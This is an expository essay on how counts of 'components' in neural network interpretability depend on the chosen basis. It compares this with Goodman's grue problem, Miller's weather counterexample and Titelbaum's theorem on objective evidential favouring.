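# Does "fewest components" depend on the description language? Simplicity, grue and the choice of basis in neural networks

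## What is being counted, and in which coordinates

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network computes by taking it apart. Researchers have no agreed definition of the parts. A "component" may be an individual neuron, a direction that cuts across many neurons, a feature that a second network has learned, or a piece of the weights. When two accounts of a network explain its behaviour about equally well, researchers tend to prefer the one with fewer components, for the same reason that other scientists prefer simpler theories. But the number of components depends on what the analyst chose to count, so a low count might reflect that choice rather than something about the network.

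### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to check by hand already has the problem. It takes one number, $x$, and returns its absolute value. It contains two neurons. Each multiplies the input by a fixed number, called a weight, and then applies a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line. The nonlinearity here is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. One neuron has weight 1 and the other has weight −1, and the output adds them up:

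$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The weights are fixed after training, but the activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ change with the input. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a program's binary code and the activations to its memory. On this analogy, choosing components is like deciding where one variable in memory stops and the next begins.

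Two analysts set out to describe the network. One lists the neurons. The other prefers different axes. The pair $(h_1, h_2)$ is a point in a plane, and a basis is a set of directions that serve as axes for locating such points. A rotation turns the axes and keeps all lengths and angles as they were, so the point stays where it is and only its coordinates change. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

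$$u = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

| Input $x$ | Neurons $(h_1, h_2)$ | Non-zero neurons | Rotated $(u, v)$ | Non-zero rotated values | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 0) | 1 | (2.12, −2.12) | 2 | 3 |
| −2 | (0, 2) | 1 | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 | 2 |

The neuron analyst counts components input by input. At most one neuron is on at a time, while the rotated account always needs two numbers. The rotation analyst counts the directions that the output depends on. Since $y = \sqrt{2}\,u$, the output depends only on $u$ and $v$ can be dropped, while the neuron account needs both neurons to cover all inputs. Both analysts have the arithmetic right. The rotated coordinates are also interpretable, since up to a constant, $u$ is the size of the input and $v$ is the input with its sign flipped.

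The neuron analyst can reply that ReLU acts on $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately and that nothing in the network computes $u$ before the final sum, so any account of how the network gets its answer must include the neurons. This is a good reply, but it appeals to how the network works, not to the length of the description.

### The same choice in a language model

Most of today's language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through a residual stream. For each token, the stream is a vector, the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer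 perceptron) layers work on each token separately and contain the neurons. In an MLP layer, a matrix of weights turns the stream's vector into a longer list of hidden values, a nonlinearity acts on each value, and a second matrix turns the result back into a vector of the stream's size. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, if one folds a normalisation step into them. An engineer can therefore rotate the stream, rotate those matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so the architecture does not make any of the stream's coordinates special. The hidden values of an MLP layer are different because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately and would give different results along other axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*,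 call a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special, and they typically reserve the word "neuron" for those directions. They caution that a privileged basis makes it worth asking whether neurons correspond to anything meaningful, but does not guarantee that they do.

The number of components can depend heavily on where in the network one counts them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of components that account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. They set every component outside the chosen set to its average value and checked whether the model still favoured the right verb form. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which is one matrix multiplication later. They hypothesise that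 the nonlinearity causes the difference, because it privileges the neurons' axes and leaves the output's axes arbitrary.

### The active count

A common measure is the active count, written L0, which is the number of components with a non-zero value on a given input, usually averaged over many inputs. For any input except zero, the absolute-value network has an active count of one when the components are neurons and two when they are rotated directions.

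The active count is appealing as a measure of simplicity mostly for practical reasons. Explaining why a model produced a particular word means accounting only for the components that were on, which should take much less work if there were 50 than if there were 5,000. Another reason is the long-standing hypothesis that many natural variables are sparse, meaning absent or zero most of the time, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) appeal to in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Most text has nothing to do with Korean or tax law, for example, so a component that tracked either should be off for nearly everything the model processes, and a set of such components should have a low active count.

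A badly chosen basis can hide this completely. Suppose a property of the text corresponds to one direction in a residual stream of $d$ dimensions, and that direction is random relative to the axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculate that the property contributes about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude to each coordinate. In one of their models, which had 1,280 dimensions, an analyst using random axes would record about 1,280 active components, each with about a thirty-sixth of the original magnitude, where an analyst with the right axis would record only one.

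ReLU produces exact zeros, but the smoother nonlinearities in many current models hardly ever do, so researchers also have to decide how small an activation must be to count as zero. One method keeps the most strongly activated neurons on each token, sets the others to zero and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied it to 23 open models, allowing the loss, a measure of prediction error, to rise by 2.9 percent, a figure taken from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell with size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed per token rose, and the largest model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Whether bigger models are sparser therefore depends on whether one counts the share or the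 number of neurons, even when the basis stays the same.

### Why researchers looked beyond neurons

A short list of neurons is a short explanation only if each neuron on it can be described briefly, and many neurons can't be. Bricken and colleagues found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) now argues that the field misread such cases.

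The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network encodes, though Olah admits that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find. The hypothesis relies on the fact that a space with many dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too, and this interference can cause errors. If each feature is rare, though, two are seldom active at once, so interference causes few errors.

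Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect on purpose by training small networks to compress a list of invented features into fewer dimensions than there were features and then reconstruct the list. When there were five features, usually on, and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely on, it stored more of them, in directions that overlapped. A linear network, without the ReLU at the end, never did this.

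Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A to D, which appear one at a time and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. From this reasoning and their failed attempts to train clean models, they concluded that forcing a language model's neurons to be sparse would not make them readable.

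If superposition is right, reading neurons one at a time works poorly, because the interpretable units are directions, there are more of them than neurons, and each neuron carries a mixture of several. Rotating the basis can't fix this, because the new basis has the same number of axes. Researchers therefore looked for larger sets of directions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two other reasons for the move: the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and single facts seemed to involve many neurons at once. They have since reported evidence that weakens all three reasons. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), the preference for learned features rests largely on automated tests that rate them as more interpretable than neurons.

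The best-known tool from this search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity in the dictionary, so most entries stay at zero on any one input.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096, eight times the number of neurons. "Fewest components" can mean the smallest dictionary or the fewest components in use at a time, and an SAE of this kind enlarges the dictionary to reduce the number in use.

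### Three questions in one phrase

People who recommend the account with the fewest components may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers need not agree.

They may be asking whether one description is shorter than another. An analyst can answer this by arithmetic after fixing the components, the inputs and the method of counting. The two analysts of the absolute-value network would agree about length once they agreed on what to count.

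They may be asking whether the description would still be shorter in every reasonable language. That depends heavily on which languages count as reasonable, since any description shrinks to one symbol in a language that has a word for the whole thing. A third analyst could name the entire two-neuron network "abs" and report a single component that is active on every non-zero input and wholly determines the output. This description would match or beat both colleagues' descriptions on both counts. Most people would call that cheating, but it is not easy to say which rule it breaks. Philosophers met this difficulty long before interpretability researchers did, in Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue".

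Or they may be asking whether the parts of the description correspond to anything in the network. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They stayed agnostic, though they took the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues could answer the question for their toy networks because they had invented the features themselves and could compare the learned directions with them. Nobody has a known set of features to compare against for a language model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating an SAE as revealing "the" unique feature basis.

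A tidy explanation is weak evidence that its parts are real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that standard methods, including SAEs, produce plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so the explanations cannot describe anything the networks learned.

The usual stronger test is ablation, which means removing a component and checking whether the output changes. Ablation rules out many bad accounts, but both analysts' accounts of the absolute-value network pass. As they predict, removing $h_1$ spoils the answer only for positive inputs, removing $u$ spoils it for every input except zero, and removing $v$ changes nothing. The neuron analyst can still point out that the ReLU acts on $h_1$ and $h_2$, not on $u$ and $v$. How far that argument applies to a trained model with many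 thousands of neurons is partly an empirical question.

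## Grue: how renaming predicates reverses a ranking

The analyst who named the whole two-neuron network "abs" changed the vocabulary but not the network. Philosophers have argued about such changes since the 1940s, at first in connection with prediction. Carl Hempel, Rudolf Carnap and other logicians wanted rules for telling, from the form of sentences alone, whether observations support a hypothesis, just as formal logic had provided rules for deduction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that no such rules could work, most famously in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

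### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

Suppose every emerald anyone examined before some time $t$ was green. It seems reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green. The rule behind this conclusion is roughly that if all the examined things of some kind had a property, one should expect the rest to have it too.

Goodman then introduces the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examined it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examined it before $t$ and it is blue. Nothing has to change colour at $t$ to be grue. An emerald that miners dig up after $t$ is grue if it was blue all along.

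Every emerald examined before $t$ was green, and therefore also grue. The same rule that leads from the reports of green emeralds to "all emeralds are green" also leads from equally true reports of grue emeralds to "all emeralds are grue". Both conclusions fit every emerald examined before $t$, but the first implies that all the others are green and the second that they are blue. If the definition said "red" instead of "blue", the same rule would lead to the conclusion that the others are red.

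A rule against words whose definitions mention a time would not reliably exclude "grue" and keep "green", because which definitions mention a time depends on which words are basic. Goodman shows this by adding a partner for grue. A thing is bleen if someone examined it before $t$ and it is blue, or if nobody did and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need to mention a time to define "green", so the rule would exclude "green" instead.

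| Word | Applies to things examined before $t$ that are | Applies to other things that are |
|---|---|---|
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |
| green | grue | bleen |
| blue | bleen | grue |

The definitions of green and blue have exactly the same form as those of grue and bleen. These people's dictionary mentions a time in its definition of "green", so a ban on words defined by reference to a time would rule out "grue" in English but "green" in their language. Counting words doesn't help either, because "all emeralds are green" is the short hypothesis for us but the long one for them.

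Banning predicates with complicated definitions would rule out words that people readily use in predictions, as Titelbaum (2010) points out in *Not Enough There There*. "Bilaterally symmetrical" is a complex property if the basic ones are having a fin on the left and having a fin on the right. During graduate school, "at home" picked out three different places for Titelbaum at different times, but it was still safe to predict that Titelbaum would be there at the end of the day. Grue's definition has two parts, but the set of grue things is no more disjointed than any other set unless one has already decided that the colours are basic.

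The grue example is meant to show that a general method is missing, so it is no answer to say that nobody would ever use such a word. Titelbaum compares that reply to answering Gödel's incompleteness theorem by saying that nobody wanted to prove that particular sentence anyway.

### A bent curve that becomes a straight line

The same thing happens when scientists fit curves to data. Suppose measurements at $x = 0$, 1 and 2 give $y = 0$, 1 and 2. The line $y = x$ goes through all three points, but so does the curve $y = x^3 - 3x^2 + 3x$. At $x = 3$ the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. Most people would choose the line because it is simpler, and they could support this by counting terms, since the line has one and the curve has three.

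Now let someone record a different quantity,

$$z = y - x(x-1)(x-2).$$

The product on the right is zero at all three measured points, so the recorded values of $z$ are also 0, 1 and 2. But the two hypotheses have swapped shapes:

| Hypothesis | In terms of $y$ | Terms | In terms of $z$ | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | $y = x$ | 1 | $z = -x^3 + 3x^2 - x$ | 3 |
| Curve | $y = x^3 - 3x^2 + 3x$ | 3 | $z = x$ | 1 |

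A person who records $z$ and prefers straight lines will predict $z = 3$ at $x = 3$, which means $y = 9$. Defining $z$ in terms of $y$ doesn't show that $z$ is artificial, since $y$ can equally well be defined in terms of $z$, as $y = z + x(x-1)(x-2)$.

This $z$ is contrived, but scientists routinely change variables. For example, switching from an ordinary to a logarithmic axis turns exponential growth from a curve into a straight line, and growth by a fixed amount each year from a straight line into a curve.

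### Counting a forecaster's mistakes

The example closest to a count of components comes from a debate about scientific progress. Karl Popper wanted a way to say that one false theory is nearer to the truth than another. As Eyre recounts in *Corroboration and uncertainty* (2024), Popper's definition was seriously flawed, and in 1974 Pavel Tichý proposed a different approach. In the simplest cases, it amounts to counting mistakes. David Miller answered the same year with a counterexample about the weather.

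Suppose the weather is either hot or not, rainy or not, and windy or not, and today it is hot, rainy and windy. Forecaster A said it would be rainy and windy but not hot. Forecaster C said it would be not hot, not rainy and not windy. A made one mistake and C made three, so A seems to have been closer to the truth.

Miller then defines two new words. The weather is Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether each of "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" applies can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so these three words can express everything that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" can. The table includes a forecaster, B, who was wrong only about heat and rain.

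| | Hot, rainy, windy? | Mistakes | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan? | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes, yes, yes | 0 | yes, yes, yes | 0 |
| A | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| B | no, no, yes | 2 | no, yes, no | 2 |
| C | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

The forecasts have not changed, but A now has three mistakes and C has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker of the new language can define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and "windy" as "hot if and only if Arizonan", so the "if and only if" in the new definitions is no reason to reject them.

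The choice of words also affects what one can learn from partial information. A and B disagree only about rain, so someone who counts mistakes in the ordinary words and hears only that it rained can conclude that A did better than B, whatever the rest of the weather was like. That information isn't enough to rank them if mistakes are counted in the new words, and by that count B made fewer mistakes on the day in question.

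### The translation as a change of basis

Miller's reversal is a piece of linear algebra. Write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and add these digits by the usual rules except that $1 + 1 = 0$. Mathematicians call this system the field with two elements. The sum of two digits is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ, so "$p$ if and only if $q$" has the value $1 + p + q$. The new words are therefore

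$$m = 1 + h + r, \qquad a = 1 + h + w,$$

where $h$, $r$ and $w$ stand for hot, rainy and windy.

A forecaster's error vector is the sum of the forecast and the truth, digit by digit. It has a 1 wherever the forecast is wrong, so A's is $(1,0,0)$ and C's is $(1,1,1)$. The constant 1 in the definitions appears in both the forecast and the truth and cancels out, which leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} e_h \\ e_m \\ e_a \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} e_h \\ e_r \\ e_w \end{pmatrix}.$$

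The matrix turns $(1,0,0)$ into $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$ into $(1,0,0)$. Applying it twice gives back the original vector, which is why the two sets of definitions look alike. So the translation is a change of basis, and the number of mistakes, like the active count, is the number of non-zero coordinates. Being wrong about heat, rain and wind together is a sum of three basis vectors in the old basis and a single basis vector in the new one.

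For any two different false forecasts, there is a vocabulary in which their error counts are swapped. In this arithmetic, the only multiples of a vector are itself and zero, so any two different non-zero vectors are linearly independent, and some invertible matrix swaps them.

Averaging the number of mistakes over all vocabularies removes the dependence on any one of them, but it gives A and C the same score. With three yes-or-no words there are 168 invertible matrices, counting those that only reorder the words. Together, they send any given non-zero error vector to each of the seven non-zero vectors equally often. Three of those seven contain one mistake, three contain two and one contains three, so every false forecast averages $12/7$, or about 1.7 mistakes. A forecast that is entirely correct in one vocabulary is entirely correct in all of them, because an invertible matrix sends only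 the zero vector to zero.

### Replies to the weather example

In the absolute-value network, the neuron analyst could point to the ReLU as a reason for choosing the neuron basis. Defenders of error-counting have looked for a similar reason to prefer one weather vocabulary over another. One suggestion is that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" name real features of the world and "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" do not. An objection is that nobody could then estimate how close a theory is to the truth without first knowing which features are real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that there might be evidence for this too, such as which features enter into causal relations. One could then give each candidate vocabulary a probability and weight its error count by that probability.

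Eric Barnes tried to solve Miller's problem without addressing the metaphysics, by bringing in what the forecasters know. Britton (2004), in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties*, argues that any solution must address the metaphysics.

Tichý replied that sentences in the two languages don't mean the same things. The eight possible kinds of weather can be arranged as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one respect. The true weather and A's forecast are neighbours in the ordinary language, but their supposed translations are at opposite corners in the new one. If a possibility's place among the others is part of what makes it that possibility, the sentences are not translations and no ranking has been reversed. But on this view, physicists who formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as basic might be describing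 different possibilities from those who use mass and momentum. That is hard to accept, and the reply would be even harder to accept for a neural network, where two analysts can compute each other's coordinates from the same activations.

In 1975 Miller extended the argument from yes-or-no questions to measured quantities. Suppose two objects both move at 10 metres per second. One theory gives their speeds $u$ and $v$ as 11 and 9, and a second gives 12 and 12, so the first is closer on both. The same objects can be described by $d = u - v$ and $k = 3u - 2v$, from which the speeds can be recovered as $u = k - 2d$ and $v = k - 3d$. The true values are then $d = 0$ and $k = 10$. The first theory gives 2 and 15, and the second gives 0 and 12, so the second is now closer on both. Fitelson's *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* uses a variant of this argument against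 a well-known defence of the view that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, argues that the reversal disappears once one includes the uncertainty that real measurements and predictions always have. The reason is easiest to see for linear changes of variable. If the uncertainties in $u$ and $v$ are equal and independent, those in $d$ and $k$ are neither, because $d$ and $k$ both depend on both speeds. A suitable measure of distance takes this into account:

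$$D^2 = e^\top C^{-1} e,$$

where $e$ is the vector of errors and $C$ is the covariance matrix, which records the size of the uncertainties and how they go together. With an uncertainty of one metre per second in each speed, $D^2$ is 2 for the theory that gave 11 and 9 and 8 for its rival, and it comes out the same in $d$ and $k$. Eyre later applied the approach to the weather example as well.

This is a good answer for comparing numerical predictions. But it replaces a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison with a distance, which depends on information about the measurements that the vocabulary doesn't supply. It doesn't help someone who still wants to count non-zero coordinates.

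### Titelbaum's general result

Goodman examined only a few theories of evidence and concluded that the trouble was general. Titelbaum proves a theorem that applies to many more. It concerns a relation in which a body of evidence $e$ favours one hypothesis, $h_1$, over another, $h_2$. The relation is objective, meaning that it depends only on $e$, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and not on who is judging. If $e$ favours $h_1$ over $h_2$, it can't also favour $h_2$ over $h_1$. The theorem is that such a relation cannot have both of the following properties.

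- **Substantivity.** In at least some cases, evidence favours one hypothesis over another when the three are logically independent, meaning that any combination of them could be true or false. Almost all everyday reasoning from evidence is like this.
- **Identical treatment of predicates.** If swapping some predicates turns $h_1$ into $h_2$ and $h_2$ into $h_1$ while leaving $e$ equivalent to what it was, then $e$ doesn't favour either hypothesis. A relation without this property has a bias towards some predicates before any evidence comes in.

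The proof also assumes that each language has finitely many names and one-place predicates, and no quantifiers such as "all" or "some". The predicates must be logically independent, and the language must be rich enough to express whatever matters to the evidence. If a language is rich enough, so is any language that can express everything in it. Finally, the proof assumes that there is always another independent property to add, such as whether an object's mass in grams has a 3 in the first decimal place.

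One of Titelbaum's examples of favouring shows how the construction works. Someone draws a number from 1 to 10 at random, and the evidence is that it is from 1 to 5. This seems to favour the hypothesis that the number is odd over the hypothesis that it is from 4 to 7, since three of the five remaining numbers are odd and only two are in that range. Setting aside 5, which fits both hypotheses, and 2, which fits neither, leaves 1 and 3 for the first hypothesis and 4 for the second.

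We can use an independent fact, such as whether a coin landed heads, to divide the 4 into "4 with heads" and "4 with tails", so that each side has two possibilities within the evidence. Outside the evidence, each side already has one, the number 9 on one side and the number 6 on the other. We can then define predicates $F$ and $G$ so that the possibilities that fit only "odd" are $G$ and not $F$, and those that fit only "between 4 and 7" are $F$ and not $G$. Two more predicates distinguish the possibilities within each group. Swapping $F$ and $G$ exchanges the hypotheses but leaves the evidence unchanged, so a relation that treats predicates identically can't favour either hypothesis. Titelbaum's proof shows how to do this with any three logically independent statements.

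Dividing the 4 in two doesn't make it any likelier, so each half should count for half as much. But that means weighting the possibilities as well as counting them. Titelbaum argues that the evidence alone cannot favour one hypothesis, and that a person also has to bring something like a set of weights, a preferred language or a list of special properties.

This applies to informal judgement as much as to formal rules, and Titelbaum includes procedures that look for the simplest theory consistent with the evidence. People also can't get the list of special properties from the same evidence, because they would need a list to decide which list the evidence favours. Going back and forth between a provisional list and one's judgements about evidence doesn't help either. Titelbaum proves that any such process that reaches the correct favouring relation from every starting point must already treat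 some properties differently from others.

The theorem does not rule out special properties. Perhaps people can recognise them without evidence, or perhaps evidence favours some hypotheses in a way nobody can detect. Titelbaum prefers a third view, that what the evidence favours depends partly on the person judging it. Subjective Bayesians, for example, start from a personal assignment of probabilities and update it by fixed rules, so they can agree on what follows from each assignment while disagreeing about which one to start from.

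Titelbaum thinks the best objection to the theorem is that its languages are too simple. Perceptual evidence almost certainly includes comparisons between properties, such as that two colours are alike, which these languages cannot express. Titelbaum leaves open whether the result extends to richer languages, but doubts that the extra complexity would rescue objective favouring, because if favouring depended on it, creatures with only simple evidence would have no basis for predicting anything beyond what their evidence entailed.

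The theorem also does not affect claims that the evidence implies. The absolute-value network's construction implies that its ReLU acts on $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately, and this stays true in any vocabulary. Concluding that the neurons are therefore the right components to count requires the further assumption that what the nonlinearity acts on matters more than what the output depends on.

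## What could make one vocabulary better than another

If Titelbaum is right, evidence alone can't favour "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue", so people who expect the next emerald to be green must be relying on something besides the emeralds they have seen. Goodman proposed one account of what that is, and other philosophers have proposed many alternatives.

### The record of past predictions

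Goodman's answer follows David Hume, who thought that people predict out of habit. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, the chapter that introduces grue, Goodman calls Hume's view "refreshingly non-cosmic". For Goodman, the habits that matter are habits of language. People have used "green" in countless predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so "green" is better entrenched.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives the resulting rule. A hypothesis is projectible, or fit to extend to new cases, if it meets two conditions. First, it has some supporting instances, no counterexamples and some cases still to examine. Second, every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden by one with an equally good record and a better entrenched predicate. Before $t$, the green hypothesis therefore overrides the grue one. Predictions made with other words for the same things, such as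 "vert", also count towards the entrenchment of "green". A new term can inherit entrenchment from an older one it derives from, so the rule still allows scientists to coin words.

A community that had always used "grue" and "bleen" would have the opposite record, and by the same rule its members should expect blue emeralds. Goodman could accept this because he didn't think anyone could justify induction from outside our inductive practice. He saw the task as finding rules that fit the inferences people accept on reflection, adjusting the rules and the judgements to each other. He thought logicians justified the rules of deduction in the same way.

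A more damaging objection applies the grue problem to the record of past predictions. Everything people correctly called "green" before $t$ was also grue, so their predictions are equally consistent with their having projected grue. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, concludes that facts about entrenchment are no more accessible than facts about which classes matter to nature. The Kripke-Wittgenstein paradox is that a person's past sums don't settle whether "plus" meant addition or some other operation that has given the same answers so far.

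Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, answers the paradox about "plus" by appealing to what people do. Someone who carries out the steps of addition is adding, however a sceptic redescribes the steps. One could say the same about colour words, since speakers looked at the emerald without consulting a calendar. But then "green" owes its advantage to how people make colour judgements rather than to its record of past predictions.

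### Similarity, inherited and revised

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), the philosopher W. V. Quine used similarity to explain why green things form a kind and grue things do not. Two green emeralds resemble each other, but a grue emerald from before $t$ and one from after $t$ don't, because the first is green and the second is blue.

Quine thought that some sense of similarity had to be innate. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example: an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will then respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without what Quine called a "prior spacing of qualities", all stimuli would be equally alike, and no creature could form a habit.

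An innate sense of similarity might still be a poor guide to the world. Quine argues that natural selection made ours a good one, because animals that grouped things badly made bad predictions and left fewer descendants (the passage is reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). But selection can only have acted on past predictions. If $t$ is in the future, ancestors who grouped things by grue would have made the same successful predictions as ours and had just as many children.

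Quine would not have seen this as a refutation, because he was using one part of science, evolution, to explain why people are good at another, not trying to justify induction to someone who doubted all of it. He also didn't think the innate standard was final. People's sense of similarity changes as they grow up, and scientists eventually replace it with standards based on theory, as when zoologists class whales with mammals despite their fishlike shape.

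### Properties that are natural in themselves

David Lewis wanted a distinction between properties that didn't depend on people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains, Lewis held that every set of actual and possible objects has a corresponding property. There are therefore vastly more properties than anyone could use, and grue is as much a property as green. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argued that a small minority of properties are perfectly natural, with mass and charge as the usual examples. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Grue is less natural than green because its definition includes those of green and blue, plus a date.

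Lewis needed this distinction partly to solve the same kind of problem as that of the analyst who named a whole network "abs". He held that the laws of nature come from whichever system of truths best combines simplicity with informativeness. But someone could take any system, however complicated, and invent a predicate $F$ that applies to exactly the things in worlds where that system is true. "Everything is $F$" would then be as simple as a theory can get and would imply everything the system implies. Lewis therefore required the basic words of a theory to stand for perfectly natural properties. $F$ then needs a very long definition, so the theory is no longer simple. In *No Work for a Theory of Universals*, Eddon and Meacham assess several later accounts of laws that are meant to work without perfectly natural properties.

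The main difficulty is finding out which properties are natural. Nobody can observe that mass is perfectly natural. Physicists might infer it from the success of theories about mass, but on Titelbaum's argument, that induction would already require a preferred list of properties. One reply is that scientists don't need the right list to start with. Khalidi describes scientific categories as corrigible: scientists look for categories that support new generalisations and explanations, and revise them until they match real divisions in nature. This describes well how chemists came to prefer some classifications to others, but it doesn't exclude grue. For any successful category, there is another that differs from it only after some future date, and that has therefore had exactly the same successes so far.

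The properties physicists regard as basic also may not be the ones people should use in everyday predictions. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Brian Weatherson distinguishes the properties that ground all other truths from those that it is rational to project, and asks whether the same properties can fill both roles. Pruss (2021) calls green, for example, messy in itself but perfectly natural "for us", because people can observe it directly. Pruss argues that we should trust properties that are natural only in this sense because it is human nature to do so, and our nature sets the standards for our reasoning. Gómez Sánchez similarly expects the authority of naturalness to depend partly on facts about us, such as our goals and the limits on what we can know, and doesn't regard this as a defect.

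### Convex regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometrical test, most fully in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), in which projectible properties are convex regions of a conceptual space. People's concepts of colour, for example, form a space with dimensions such as hue and brightness, where nearby points are similar colours. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

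This rules out grue. Let $c$ be a thing's hue, from 0 for pure green to 1 for pure blue, with the boundary at 0.5. Let $\tau$ be the number of years after $t$ at which someone first examines it, with negative values for times before $t$. The points $(c, \tau) = (0, -1)$ and $(1, 9)$ are both grue. The point $(0.2, 1)$ lies one fifth of the way from the first to the second, but it represents a green thing first examined after $t$, so it is not grue. Grue is therefore not convex, whereas green is, because it contains every point with $c$ below 0.5, whatever the value of $\tau$.

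But someone can replace $c$ with another coordinate:

$$c' = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } \tau < 0 \\ 1 - c & \text{if } \tau \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

Grue is now the region where $c'$ is below 0.5, which is convex, and green now switches from one side of 0.5 to the other at $t$. The convexity test depends on the choice of dimensions, just as Goodman's definitions depend on the choice of basic words.

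Defenders can reply that the theorist does not choose the dimensions. Psychologists ask people which colours look alike and find the arrangement of points that best fits the answers, and $c'$ would fit them badly. This is reasonable, but it relies on the sense of similarity that Quine described. John Pollock's *Inductive Kinds* acknowledges a similar dependence. It explains how people form kinds by noticing clusters in a "quality space" whose dimensions are properties that are already projectible.

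Convexity still depends less on the choice of coordinates than a count of components does. Any invertible linear change of coordinates, such as a rotation, takes straight lines to straight lines, so a convex region remains convex. The two analysts of the absolute-value network would disagree about how many components are active, but they would agree on which regions of their plane are convex, so they couldn't use convexity to decide whose axes are better.

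### If nobody had looked

Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that "grue" is a perfectly good predicate, but that we can't infer that unexamined emeralds are grue, because the examined ones wouldn't have been grue if nobody had examined them before $t$. They would still have been green. The same problem arises with ordinary predicates like "red". A diner who has only ever seen cooked lobsters, all of them red, shouldn't conclude that lobsters in the sea are red, because the cooked ones wouldn't have been red if nobody had cooked them.

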